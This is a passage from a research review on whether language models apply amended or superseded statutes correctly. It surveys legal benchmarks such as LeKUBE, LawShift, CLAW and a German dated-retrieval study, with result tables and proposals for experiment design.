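A model can copy an amended subsection perfectly and still apply it wrongly to a client's case. The clearest evidence comes from the nonsense statutes, where memory of the law can't be the cause. GPT-3 received a short invented statute and one fact, such as "Alexis is a portle", and had to decide whether a given subsection applied to Alexis. On the simplest statutes it was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In almost all its errors, it said a subsection applied when it did not.

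Getting better at copying statutes does not necessarily make a model better at applying them. BLT's fine-tuning made GPT-3.5-turbo nearly perfect at copying, but Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that its accuracy at applying nonsense statutes fell from 79% to 67%, because it had learned to give short answers and cut off its reasoning.

Sun and colleagues found that memory interferes less with copying than with drawing conclusions, so the error rates in BLT may understate how often the same models would apply the old rule.

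### Leaked answers and newer models

BLT's questions and answers went online in November 2023. The training data of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extend several months beyond that date, so both models may have been trained on them. Leaked answers inflate scores on any benchmark, but here they also weaken the test of whether a model follows the prompt over its memory. A model that has learned the edited subsection from them has both versions in its weights, so it could reproduce the edited text from memory.

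New prompts largely solve this problem, and BLT's program can generate almost unlimited numbers of them. In the run of 1,000 new prompts, GPT-4o still returned the original text ten times. A model may also have practised the task on BLT's much larger set of training examples, and new prompts do not remove that advantage.

The newest models in the paper are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the amended-text task on models from 2025 or 2026. More recent legal benchmarks test other things. *NitiBench+* (2026) supplies Thai statutes to models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, but it grades their legal answers rather than copies of the text. *Beyond the Haystack* (Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested recall from altered legal texts, but it used court opinions issued after the models' training cutoff, so the models had not memorised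 the originals. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) gave models misleading legal documents with multiple-choice questions and found that they relied too much on the supplied text, which is the opposite failure.

If current models make the copying error less often, a rerun would need many more prompts than the original to detect it. At a true rate of one error per 1,000 prompts, a run of 1,000 prompts would have a 37% chance of producing no errors.

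## Invented amendments that change the answer to a case

To test whether a model can both copy an amended rule and apply it, researchers rewrite a statute, put the new text in the prompt and describe a case that comes out differently under the old and new wording.

Suppose an experimenter changes the deadline in section 574b from "two months" before the end of the lease to "three months". The experimenter then asks about a tenant who objected ten weeks before the end, after the landlord had properly informed the tenant of the right to object. The objection is in time under the real section but late under the rewritten one. A copying test such as BLT would only require the model to reproduce the sentence containing "three months". Here the model also has to compare three months with ten weeks and conclude that the objection was late.

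No model can have learned an invented amendment in training, because it did not exist until the researchers wrote it. A model that reliably gives the new answer must therefore be using the prompt. The researchers also don't have to find out each model's training cutoff or wait for a legislature to change the right kind of rule. As with BLT, this advantage weakens once they publish their test.

A drawback of invented amendments is that the old rule is still the real law, so an answer of "in time" is correct legal advice. The prompt therefore has to make clear that the supplied wording applies. The new rule should also be believable, unlike some of the contradictions that Sun and colleagues used.

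### How LeKUBE rewrites Chinese law

Wang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *LeKUBE*, applied this design to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. They hired annotators from law schools to rewrite 180 articles, and gave each annotator whole chapters so that changes to related articles would not contradict each other. Each rewrite used one of three kinds of edit:

- In 82 articles, the annotator changed the behaviour pattern, meaning what the article permits, requires or forbids.
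- In 50, the annotator changed the legal consequence, such as the penalty.
- In 48, the annotator changed a constituent element, which is a condition for the article to apply.

For each article, the annotator also wrote a multiple-choice question about a fictional case or legal scenario, and the edit changes the correct answer. A second annotator checked the work.

In the benchmark's other tasks, a model has to recite the new article when given its number, name the article when given its new text, and judge whether a particular detail has changed. A further 60 unchanged articles are used to test whether an update damages the model's knowledge of other law.

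Wang and colleagues tested four small, now dated models. BaiChuan2-13B-Chat and ChatGLM3-6B are general models, while ChatLaw-13B and LegalAID-7B specialise in Chinese law. The researchers first trained the two general models further on a collection of China's national laws, regulations and judicial interpretations, because the experiment required models that had already learned the old law.

This extra training may not have worked equally well for both. Before any update, BaiChuan2 could name the article from its new text 51% of the time and LegalAID 47%, but ChatGLM3 could do so only 9% of the time and ChatLaw 4%. A model that had memorised an article should often recognise it after a small edit. The scores therefore suggest that ChatGLM3 and ChatLaw had little memory of the old articles that could override the new text. They are only a rough sign, because recognising a text is a different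 skill from knowing its content.

### Case answers under each method

The researchers compared models with no update, models with the new article in the prompt (the gold-text condition), two search systems and five ways of changing the weights. Each table cell gives the percentage of new articles the model recited exactly, then the percentage of case questions it answered correctly under the new law.

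| Method | BaiChuan2 | ChatGLM3 | ChatLaw | LegalAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1 / 42 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 27 | 1 / 37 |
| New article in the prompt | 32 / 64 | 39 / 49 | 34 / 45 | 51 / 44 |
| Search with BM25 | 7 / 45 | 11 / 41 | 12 / 23 | 17 / 35 |
| Search with Lawformer | 1 / 43 | 0 / 36 | 0 / 29 | 1 / 32 |
| Full fine-tuning | 77 / 44 | 93 / 40 | 1 / 0 | 94 / 40 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 / 42 | 0 / 41 | 0 / 27 | 2 / 35 |
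| Self-Edit | 100 / 47 | 98 / 33 | 24 / 37 | 70 / 38 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 1 / 42 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 27 | 1 / 37 |
| ROME | 3 / 0 | 0 / 39 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Every model scored best on the cases when it was given the article. Out of 180 cases, BaiChuan2 went from 76 right answers to 116. LegalAID went from 67 to 79, a gain small enough that chance could explain much of it.

Without having seen the new law, the models still gave the new answer in 27% to 42% of cases, which is surprisingly high. Every edit changes the answer to its question, so a model that knew all the old articles and applied them correctly would have scored zero. The models must often have been guessing or misapplying the old rule, and they presumably still did some of this when the new article was in the prompt.

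The errors in the gold-text condition therefore can't all be attributed to memory. BaiChuan2 answered 36% of the cases wrongly and LegalAID 56%. These figures are upper limits on the rate of memory override, which would be that high only if every wrong answer were the one the old law gives. Wang and colleagues report how many answers were right but not which wrong options the models chose, so a memorisation ratio can't be calculated.

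Even with the article in the prompt, the four models recited it exactly only 32% to 51% of the time. This is a strict measure for articles averaging 124 characters, since one wrong character counts as a failure. LegalAID copied the articles best but scored lowest on the cases, so its difficulty with the cases probably came from applying the articles.

### Reciting an article without using it

Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, to train each model to give the new text of an article when asked for it by number. Three of the four models learned this well, reciting 77%, 93% and 94% of the new articles. On the 180 case questions, BaiChuan2 then got four more right than before, ChatGLM3 three fewer and LegalAID five more. The three models also improved little or not at all at naming an article from its text. The training had apparently taught them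 to recite the new text when asked for an article by number, but not to use it for other kinds of request.

A correct recitation is therefore poor evidence that a model will apply the current law. A user might check a model by asking for the text of a section, see the new wording, and then receive advice based on something else.

The same training affected ChatLaw differently, leaving it unable to recite the articles or answer the cases. When the researchers trained a separate copy on each chapter, ChatLaw's score on the cases stayed at its original 27%. The full set of updates seems to have damaged the model's general ability to answer.

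Self-Edit is meant to teach application directly. The model writes questions about the new article, answers them with the article in view, and then trains on those answers along with the text. BaiChuan2 learned to recite all 180 articles this way, but its case score rose only from 42% to 47%. ChatLaw improved by more, while ChatGLM3 got worse. The method also damaged other abilities. When BaiChuan2 was given an article's text and asked to name the article, it mentioned any article in only 2% of its replies. Self-Edit took nearly three hours for BaiChuan2, compared with half an hour for full fine-tuning.

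The remaining methods change fewer weights. LoRA adds a small set of new weights and trains only those. It had almost no effect here, possibly because the settings were too cautious. Knowledge Neurons and ROME are designed to find the places in the network that store a fact and edit them directly. Knowledge Neurons changed almost nothing. ROME left three of the four models unable to follow instructions, so their scores of zero on the cases are not evidence of which law they had stored.

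Researchers had mostly tested such editing methods on short facts. In CounterFact, a standard test set, new answers average under seven letters, while articles of China's Criminal Law average 136 Chinese characters.

All these methods try to put the new law into the model's memory. LeKUBE does not test the different approach of training a model to prefer whatever its prompt contains.

### Searching a store that holds both versions

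Wang and colleagues built a collection of 110,750 documents for the two search systems, BM25 and Lawformer. It contained the laws and judicial interpretations from before and after the update, with each name prefixed by "previous version of" or "latest version of". BM25 matches words, while Lawformer, a language model for long Chinese legal texts, compares numerical representations of meaning. Each system added its three best results to the prompt.

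Neither BM25 nor Lawformer helped much with the cases. BM25 raised BaiChuan2's score by 3 percentage points, compared with 22 points when it was given the gold text, and lowered the other three models' scores. Lawformer raised two models' scores slightly and lowered the other two.

A short description of a case may share few words with the article that decides it, so the search may not return that article among its three results. The search may also rank the old version above the nearly identical new one. If both versions reach the prompt, the model may still apply the wrong one despite the labels. The case scores don't show how often each of these failures happened.

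In the recitation task, BM25 found the requested article for 52% of the requests, and Lawformer never did. If the models had copied the articles BM25 found as reliably as they copied the gold text, they would have recited about 17% to 26% of all the articles, depending on the model. They actually recited 7% to 17%. The two extra documents in the prompt therefore probably made recitation worse, beyond the effect of failed retrieval, although the articles BM25 found may also have been harder to copy.

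Search worked much better when the task was to name an article from its text. BaiChuan2 improved from 51% to 87% with BM25 and to 90% with Lawformer. The search was easy because the question contained the article's own words, and it didn't matter which version the search returned because both have the same article number. A system can therefore do very well on a test of legal retrieval and still return repealed wording half the time.

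### LawShift and predicted judgments

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses invented amendments to test models that predict court judgments from the facts of criminal cases. The benchmark covers many more kinds of change than LeKUBE because it divides each article into parts and varies them one at a time.

This made-up provision shows the six parts: "A company manager who intentionally takes company funds of more than 10,000 yuan shall be imprisoned for up to three years."

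| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Subject | A company manager |
| Subjective condition | Intentionally |
| Action | Takes |
| Object | Company funds |
| Objective condition | More than 10,000 yuan |
| Term sentence | Up to three years in prison |

Han and colleagues then make three broad kinds of change to the article. They can widen or narrow its scope, for instance from managers to all employees, add or remove a condition, such as the requirement of intent, or change the length of the sentence it sets. Combining these changes with the parts of the article gives 31 types of revision.

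No court has applied an invented article, so there are no judgments to compare the predictions with. The researchers instead use metamorphic testing, a software testing technique that checks whether an output changes as it should when the input changes. In the example, if the amendment extends the article to all employees and the facts describe an accountant who took the money, the prediction should change from not covered to covered. If the facts describe a manager, the prediction should stay the same. A model passes if it gives the expected output for the edited facts.

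The study tested five models from three generations: neural networks built for this task, smaller pretrained language models, and large language models. All three kinds were reliable when the prediction should have stayed the same but did poorly when it should have changed. The large language models adapted better than the others only when the amendment changed the sentence. One likely reason is that a model can take a new prison term directly from the article, but has to match a change in scope to the facts of the case.

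A model that ignored the amendment would also pass every test in which the outcome should stay the same and fail every test in which it should change. Han and colleagues therefore had good reason to separate the two kinds of test. An average over both would make such a model look fairly competent, and the more no-change tests it included, the better the model would look.

Han and colleagues also found that every model did better on changes that the text stated explicitly than on changes it expressed through rephrasing. They take this as a sign that the models may be matching keywords without understanding what the revised article means.

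More recent models have done reasonably well on a similar task. In *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models cases from Chinese environmental enforcement with an original and an altered provision. Some of the alterations should not affect the result. The top five models overall scored between 69.9 and 77.6 out of 100 on this task, with GPT-5.5 at 76.9. They scored between 82.8 and 89.4 on identifying the type of penalty, an ordinary task in the same benchmark. The two tasks use different cases and scoring, so the gap does not measure the effect of altering the law, but the altered-law task is clearly still harder for these models than copying a deadline.

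### Whether a wrong answer came from memory

A model can give the old answer without having used the old law. Han and colleagues' own explanation for the LawShift results is keyword matching, which would produce the same failures even in a model with no memory of the statute. A model that matches keywords may miss the significance of a wider scope if "manager" appears in many similar cases and "accountant" in few. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the results to models falling back on outdated concepts from their training data.

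The answer "in time" for the tenant who objected ten weeks before the end of the lease could result from several different errors. The model may have used the two-month deadline from its training data. It might also have read "three months" correctly but compared it wrongly with ten weeks, or confused the date of the notice with the date of the objection. Or it might favour tenants when uncertain.

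Several findings cast doubt on memory as the explanation. Recent models usually accept a single supplied claim, and Jeripity Venkata found that four of the five models did so almost as often when they were most certain of a different answer. Molfetta and colleagues found that larger models tended to trust altered legal texts more, although the prompt allowed models to discount misleading material. GPT-3's mistakes with nonsense statutes showed that reasoning errors also occur when the supplied text doesn't conflict with memory.

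A model may also not know the old law. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a model answering from memory was wrong on 60% of the housing law questions in Housing Statute QA. A system that combined the model's own answers with the supplied documents did no better than one that used only the documents.

Memory override may still cause some of the errors, since a case question requires the kind of reasoning that suffered from conflicts in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. It is hard to measure how many errors the conflict causes.

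### Asking the same question with the old text, the new text and no text

The best way to separate these causes is to ask each question three times, changing only the statute in the prompt. The run with no statute shows what the model answers from memory. The run with the old text shows whether it can apply the familiar rule to these facts. The run with the amended text shows whether it follows the amendment.

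The runs with no text and with the new text are the standard experiment on knowledge conflicts, which *That's Deprecated!* applies to programming code. The additional run with the old text tests whether the model can do the legal reasoning at all.

The right answer for the tenant's objection is "in time" under the old text and "late" under the new text.

| No text | Old text | New text | Most likely explanation |
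|---|---|---|---|
| In time | In time | Late | The model held the old rule and followed the new one |
| In time | In time | In time | Memory override, a missed edit or trouble applying the new rule |
| Late | In time | Late | The model followed both texts but did not hold the old rule |
| Late | In time | In time | The model missed or misapplied the edit, and memory is an unlikely cause |
| Either answer | Late | Either answer | The model could not apply even the old rule to these facts |

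The old-text run matters because adding any document can change an answer. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which models abandoned a correct remembered answer more than 60% of the time when the prompt contained an irrelevant passage. A change between the no-text run and the new-text run might therefore be unrelated to the amendment. The old and new texts have almost the same length and wording, so a consistent difference between those two runs is much more likely to come from the amendment.

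LeKUBE does not include a run with the old articles in the prompt, marked against the old answers. Without one, BaiChuan2's 64% in the gold-text condition is hard to interpret. If the model also scored 64% with the old articles, the conflict between the new text and its memory would not have lowered its score overall, and the errors would suggest weak legal reasoning. If it scored 90%, the 26-point difference would be a first estimate of how much the conflict lowered its score. That estimate could be too high, because the model's memory agrees with the old text and may help it reach the right answer.

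The LawShift data would allow a more complete comparison. The account triangularPeach published the data on the sharing site Hugging Face, with unrevised and revised laws for every type of change, along with unrevised and revised cases. A researcher could run both sets of cases with both sets of laws to see whether a prediction changed because of the statute or the facts.

The result in the second row of the table could still have more than one cause. A further run can narrow down the causes by putting the new rule in a statute the model can't have memorised, such as the tenancy act of an invented country. If the model answers "late" there but "in time" when the same rule appears as section 574b, the most likely reason is its memory of the real section. Asking the model to quote the deadline it applied also helps. If it quotes "two months" when the prompt contains only "three months", the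 wrong number probably came from memory.

A single question is also too little evidence, because a model guessing between two answers would produce the second row one time in eight. *Time as Structure* (2026) avoids this problem in a test of time limits. It moves the key date in each of seven cases one day at a time, from 30 days before the legal limit to 30 days after it, which gives 427 versions. A system that follows the statute should change its verdict exactly once in each case, at the limit.

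An experimenter could do the same with the tenant's objection, moving it from four months before the end of the lease to one month before. A model that follows the rewritten section will start to answer "late" at three months, and one that relies on memory will start at two. If the answer changes at some other point, or more than once, the cause is more likely to be an arithmetic error or a misreading. A model that was guessing would rarely change its answer only once and exactly at the old deadline.

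Such edits have to cover every reference to the changed detail. In an early version of the test in *Time as Structure*, the researchers changed only the key date and left other references to it in the judgment, such as a letter dated the day before. The documents then contradicted themselves. A careful system declined to answer, while a simpler one relied on a date that the researchers had forgotten to change, so the test revealed little about either system. Someone who rewrites section 574b would likewise have to change every other mention of the two-month deadline in the prompt. Otherwise a model could give the old answer because the old deadline was still in the prompt.

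## Real amendments made after the training cutoff

A real amendment that takes effect after the training cutoff, like an invented one, contains a rule that the model is unlikely to have learned. With a real amendment, however, an answer from memory is also wrong as legal advice. Such amendments are scarce, and the test needs regular renewal because each new generation of models learns some of them.

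Prior and colleagues built a test of this kind from German federal law. They also included the reverse case, in which the facts are old and the version of the law that applies to them has since been replaced.

### Building the German questions

Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past versions of its statutes. Prior and colleagues therefore used buzer.de, a private website that records successive versions of federal laws and when each took effect. They drew on six laws: the Civil Code, the Commercial Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure, the Fiscal Code, the Income Tax Act and the Federal Building Code.

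A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote all the questions and reference answers. For the *post-cutoff questions*, a program randomly picked a section with a version that took effect after 1 November 2024 and paired that version with the previous one. Gemini then judged whether the change was substantive, for example whether it altered a right, a deadline or an amount. If it was, Gemini wrote a case that takes place after the change and whose answer depends on the new version. The question about the tenant's email under section 574b is one of these.

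The *pre-amendment questions* require an older version of the law. In one, set in March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver suspected of drunk driving, although a judge is available. The order is unlawful because the officer needed the judge's approval at the time. Since 24 August 2017 the police have been able to order such samples themselves, so a model that applies current law gets the case wrong.

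The answer to a *multi-provision question* depends on several sections, at least one of them in an older version. For example, an auditor negligently approves faulty accounts in March 2020, which costs the company €1.2 million. Several sections of the Commercial Code make the auditor liable, and another then capped that liability at €1 million. The cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so the company would recover its whole loss under current law. Prior and colleagues did not write post-cutoff questions of this kind because too few sections had changed since November 2024.

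Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked all 697 question-and-answer pairs and accepted 312: 115 post-cutoff, 113 pre-amendment and 84 multi-provision. They rejected some because the answer contained legal errors or the question combined several separate issues. They rejected others because the change was merely editorial or the case came out the same under both versions, although Gemini had been told to avoid this. Anyone using the generated questions unchecked would have counted many of these as evidence about amendments. Of the accepted questions, 39 overlap with others on the same amendment, so the set covers somewhat fewer than 312 separate changes.

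### Four settings and a date filter

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data end before November 2024, answered the post-cutoff questions. The newer GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered the other two types of question. The post-cutoff test excluded DeepSeek because no reliable public source gives its training cutoff.

Each model answered its questions in four settings. In one it had only its memory. In another it could use the web: the GPT and Claude models decided for themselves whether to search and what to search for, while a script ran a Google search for DeepSeek and added the resulting snippets to its prompt. The remaining two settings used retrieval from the dated versions on buzer.de, which works as follows:

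1. A user submits a question, and a pattern-matching rule extracts the date of the facts, such as 20 February 2025.
2. The system excludes every version of a section that was not valid on that date.
3. The model under test names the statute that applies, such as the Civil Code.
4. The system looks for relevant sections. In one setting, it compares numerical representations of the question and the remaining text, and takes the six most similar passages. In the other, the model reads the statute's table of contents and picks a few sections.
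5. The system adds the full text of these sections to the prompt.
6. The model answers the question.

The filter leaves only one version of each section in the prompt at step 5, so the model does not have to choose between versions and can apply a different one only from memory. Prior and colleagues report that removing the filter on a subset of questions substantially reduced accuracy, but they give no figures.

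This design works best when a case has one important date. If a tenant received notice in November 2024 and objected by email in January 2025, the filter needs the January date, but a rule that finds dates by their format can't identify which event matters legally. The filter also checks only whether a version was valid on a date, not whether it applied to the facts. A question dated June 2025 about a commercial lease signed in 2023 and never changed would retrieve the new wording on text form, although under the transitional provision the old wording still applied to that lease until January 2026.

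### Results on post-cutoff questions

A second Gemini model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on four points: the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version applied. The table shows the percentage of the 115 answers that received full marks on each.

| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Provisions | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, memory only | 40 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1, web search | 47 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
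| GPT-5.1, dated retrieval by table of contents | 83 | 46 | 48 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1, dated retrieval by similarity | 83 | 50 | 47 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory only | 24 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63 | 17 | 19 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated retrieval by table of contents | 83 | 50 | 48 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated retrieval by similarity | 87 | 51 | 50 | 70 |

Dated retrieval roughly doubled GPT-5.1's correct outcomes and more than tripled Claude's. The two ways of finding sections did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference on any of the four points.

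The average scores are less strict than the full-mark rates because they include partial credit. With dated retrieval, both models averaged between 0.78 and 0.88 on every point. From memory, they averaged between 0.08 and 0.21 for reasoning and version. The 0% for reasoning means only that no answer was fully right, and many of the retrieval answers that missed full marks were partly right.

The outcome scores from memory are inflated because many of the questions are yes-or-no, and a model that guessed would get about half of those right. A model that always applied the old rule correctly would get all of them wrong. GPT-5.1's score of 40% falls between the two, and none of its reasoning was fully correct, so the score is poor evidence that it knew the new law. A model can also reach the right outcome by misapplying the old rule, as models may have done in LeKUBE.

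Claude's 24% also reflects its refusals. The memory-only prompt supplied no legal texts but told models to rely solely on the texts provided, and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. Claude gave this refusal 22 times and GPT-5.1 never did. Without the refusals, Claude's share of correct outcomes rises to 30% (28 of 93). The outcome score counts both refusals and confident statements of superseded law as failures, although a refusal is safer for the user. Prior and colleagues found such statements in most of the memory-only answers.

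Two things may explain why GPT-5.1 received full marks for the version in 14% of its answers from memory. Prior and colleagues selected sections by the date the new version took effect, so its wording may have been public before the training cutoff, as with section 574b. The grader may also have been too generous. When a legal expert rescored 192 answers, agreement with the grader was 0.75 overall on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.6 for answers from memory or web search.

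Web search helped Claude considerably and GPT-5.1 very little. The two models used different search tools, and each decided when to search. The February question does not indicate that the law changed a few weeks earlier, so a model trained on the old rule may answer without searching. If it does search, it may find pages that still describe the old rule. The scores do not show which of these problems limited GPT-5.1's gain.

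### Results on older facts

The next table covers the questions to which an older version of the law applies. Each cell gives the percentage of answers with full marks for outcome, then the percentage with full marks for version.

| Model and question type | Memory only | Web search | Dated retrieval, table of contents | Dated retrieval, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one provision | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 48 | 73 / 56 |
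| GPT-5.2, several | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 62 / 50 | 57 / 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one provision | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 81 / 68 | 79 / 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 79 / 67 | 74 / 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, one provision | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 44 / 47 | 50 / 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, several | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 45 / 32 | 39 / 30 |

Dated retrieval again gave the best results, but it helped some of the three models much more than others. DeepSeek applied the right version about four times as often on single-provision questions, yet its outcomes improved by only 7 to 13 percentage points, apparently because it had trouble applying the law correctly even with the right version in the prompt.

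Questions with several provisions were usually slightly harder. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and setting showed a statistically significant drop in average outcome score, from 0.73 to 0.60 for GPT-5.2 with similarity search (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05). With twelve comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

Prior and colleagues also looked for recency bias, a preference for newer law when an older version governs. They split the questions by fact date at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of a range from 2005 to 2024. Average outcome scores were only 0.04 to 0.06 higher for the more recent facts. The difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and so return current law. They describe the overall evidence for recency bias as mixed.

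The split tests for such a bias only indirectly. The governing version is out of date in both halves, so a model that always applied current law would fail both the 2008 and the 2020 questions, and the comparison would show no difference. The web result does show that older law is harder to find online. The researchers could measure a preference for newer law by counting how many wrong answers match the current version. Chinese judgments from around the time of the 2021 Civil Code provide more direct evidence.

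### Missed retrieval or memory override

On the post-cutoff questions, 25% to 30% of the answers with dated retrieval did not get full marks for the version. Some of these errors may be memory override, but the pattern-matching rule may also have picked the wrong date, the model may have named the wrong statute at step 3, or the search may have missed the relevant section. If the section was not in the prompt and the model gave the old rule instead, the error is stale recall.

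The search seems to have missed some sections. With retrieval, only 47% to 50% of the post-cutoff answers got full marks for citing the right provisions, although the grader and the expert agreed least on this point (0.55). On the multi-provision questions, GPT-5.2 also refused to answer 20 of 84 with similarity search, against 3 from memory, and the prompt called for a refusal when the information was insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 refused none of these questions with either form of retrieval. It may have received better sections, since each model chose the statute, or it may have supplied the missing law from memory.

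A gold-text condition, in which the prompt contains the governing version of the law, would separate these explanations. Prior and colleagues could have run one because they knew the governing version for each question.

The Thai benchmark *NitiBench+* includes gold-text runs on cases taken from court decisions. Thirteen open-weight models received the sections that the court had relied on, once as worded on the day of the decision and once as worded in September 2026. Their answers were scored on an examiner's scale from 0 to 10. The September 2026 wording lowered the average score by 0.45 points where an amendment had changed the rule that decided the case, but did not lower it where only the phrasing had changed. The models therefore responded to the version they were given.

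These runs also allow a rough check of whether models' memory of the current wording overrode the supplied text. Given the wording in force at the time, the models agreed with the court in 59.2% of answers on amended law and 61.2% on law that had not changed since. The gap would probably be larger if override were common. However, the two groups contain different cases, and most of these models had learned too little Thai law for override to be likely. The strongest commercial models had learned far more, but the comparison of old and current wording did not include them. With the right sections supplied, commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of answers, so even in late 2026 some errors remain that failed retrieval can't explain.

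### Reciting dated versions of Chinese law

*CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recite the right version of a provision, whereas the German questions test whether they can solve a case under it. The study collected 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 dated versions and divided them into 64,849 entries, down to single subparagraphs. In one task, ten models had to recite a provision given its number and version date. In the other, they had to give the number of a provision from its text.

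On the second task, the best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. Most statutes in the collection have only one version, so this figure measures general memory of Chinese law more than the ability to tell versions apart. Xu and colleagues report that leading models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, frequently cited repealed or non-existent provisions, but do not give separate rates for the two. They list wrong versions among the typical errors of DeepSeek-R1. When asked for an article from the June 2017 version of the Civil Procedure Law, it recited the article from an old version.

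DeepSeek-R1 also gave inconsistent dates for its own training cutoff. It refused to recite a law from April 2024 on the grounds that its cutoff was July 2024, three months after the law was passed. When asked about the company law of December 2023, it gave October 2023 as its cutoff. An experimenter who needs amendments from after the cutoff therefore can't rely on the model's own answer and is better off checking with a memory-only run.

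In a small trial, Xu and colleagues repeated the recitation task with models that could search the web. They describe two failures in detail:

- Doubao had to recite Article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law as of 27 June 2017. It correctly worked out that the 2014 revision was in force, but then gave the text that had been Article 11 in 1989. The 2014 revision had moved that provision to Article 12.
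- DeepSeek-R1 had to recite Article 82 of the Securities Law as of August 2014. It relied on a web page from December 1998. Its reasoning noted the date of the page but concluded from two other pages that the article had not changed. In fact the provision had become Article 89 in 2005.

Both failures can occur without the model relying on its memory over a correct document. Renumbering is a separate problem, because a search for "Article 11" can return a real provision with the right number but the wrong content. Two examples are too few to give an error rate, but they help explain why web search was unreliable in the German study.

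The date in the Doubao example is also ambiguous. Elsewhere the benchmark uses 27 June 2017 to label the 2017 revision, which was adopted that day but took effect on 1 July. The date in the prompt could therefore refer to the version adopted that day or the version then in force. Doubao's text was wrong on either reading, but a question about a provision that the 2017 revision did change would have two defensible answers.

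### Answer keys that have gone out of date

Amendments can also make a benchmark's answer key outdated. Suppose a benchmark from 2024 contains the question about the tenant's email, with the answer that the objection is invalid. A researcher who now supplies the current section 574b but grades against that key will mark a model wrong if it follows the supplied text, and will count memory override as a correct answer.

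LawBench, a widely used Chinese benchmark, asks models to recite articles of law, some of which legislators have since amended. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this in *PoliLegalLM* when they used the benchmark to evaluate their own legal model. Newer models gave the current text and lost marks for it. The team removed questions with plain errors and added "as of September 2023" to the rest. This makes the old answer key correct again, but it also changes the task, because a model trained on later data now has to recall the superseded text of any amended article.

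The team does not report how many answers were out of date. *NitiBench+* reports that 2.3% of the citations in its predecessor, a set of 3,729 questions on Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, no longer matched the current text after two years. The affected sections include the one on the minimum age for marriage. Such questions are a small share of an ordinary benchmark, but a test of amended law depends on them.

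Some test builders avoid the problem by leaving amended law out. Prior and colleagues mention GerLayQA, a collection of German questions from laypeople, whose creators removed questions if the cited statute had changed. This keeps the answers correct for longer, but the benchmark can't be used to test whether a model uses old law. *JBE-QA* (2025), a set of Japanese bar exam questions, instead comes with a warning that its answers do not update when the law changes.

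Recording dates is the more lasting solution. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose that every legal test item state the date for which its answer holds, because a fixed label hides whether a rule is obsolete, amended or not yet effective. *NitiBench+* audits 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. At least 44 cite statutes in some of their answers, but only 10 date every item and 9 identify the version of the statute. The audit concludes that none grades models on the version they apply. This is a slight overstatement, because the German study, which the audit includes, did so.

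### Commercial research tools

Lawyers often use research tools that combine a language model with a publisher's database. The publisher keeps the database current, which should make the model less likely to recall outdated law. Published evaluations of these tools have mostly counted all errors together, and they contain little about superseded statutes.

The best-known evaluation, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), largely concerns case law. According to Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the study, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34%. Some errors involved outdated authority. In one answer described in the 2024 preprint, Lexis+ AI relied on a decision that a later case had overturned. In the answers they examined closely, the researchers saw no citations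 of cases that Westlaw flags as no longer good law, but some answers discussed such cases without citing them. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), published on the legal research site LLRX, advises caution with these results because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

For statutes, the closest evidence comes from *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested the survey tools of the two large publishers on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about the unemployment insurance laws of US states. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Always answering yes would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool developed at Stanford by a team that included some of the same researchers, scored 83%.

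The answer key, compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor, was incomplete. STARA answered "yes" 181 times where the key had "no", and 135 of these answers proved right when checked, which raised its score to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not recheck all the commercial tools' answers, so those scores may be somewhat too low. In a sample of three questions, though, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives were right. Most of the errors they describe in the commercial tools involve confusing related rules, such as treating a law on deductions for child support as one on deductions for food stamps. They do not report how often these tools relied on expired law.

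When asked how states calculate weekly benefits, STARA cited expired rules for Michigan and Indiana. The Michigan rule sets the benefit at 67% of average after-tax weekly wages. It is still printed in the state's code but applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000, a limit STARA quoted in its answer. The Indiana method applies only to claims from before July 2012. Both answers were wrong according to the answer key, although the question did not specify whether expired rules should count.

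A date filter like the one in the German study would not exclude these rules, because they are part of the version in force today. The model has to find the date limit in the supplied text and compare it with the date of the claim.

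## Court judgments decided under repealed law

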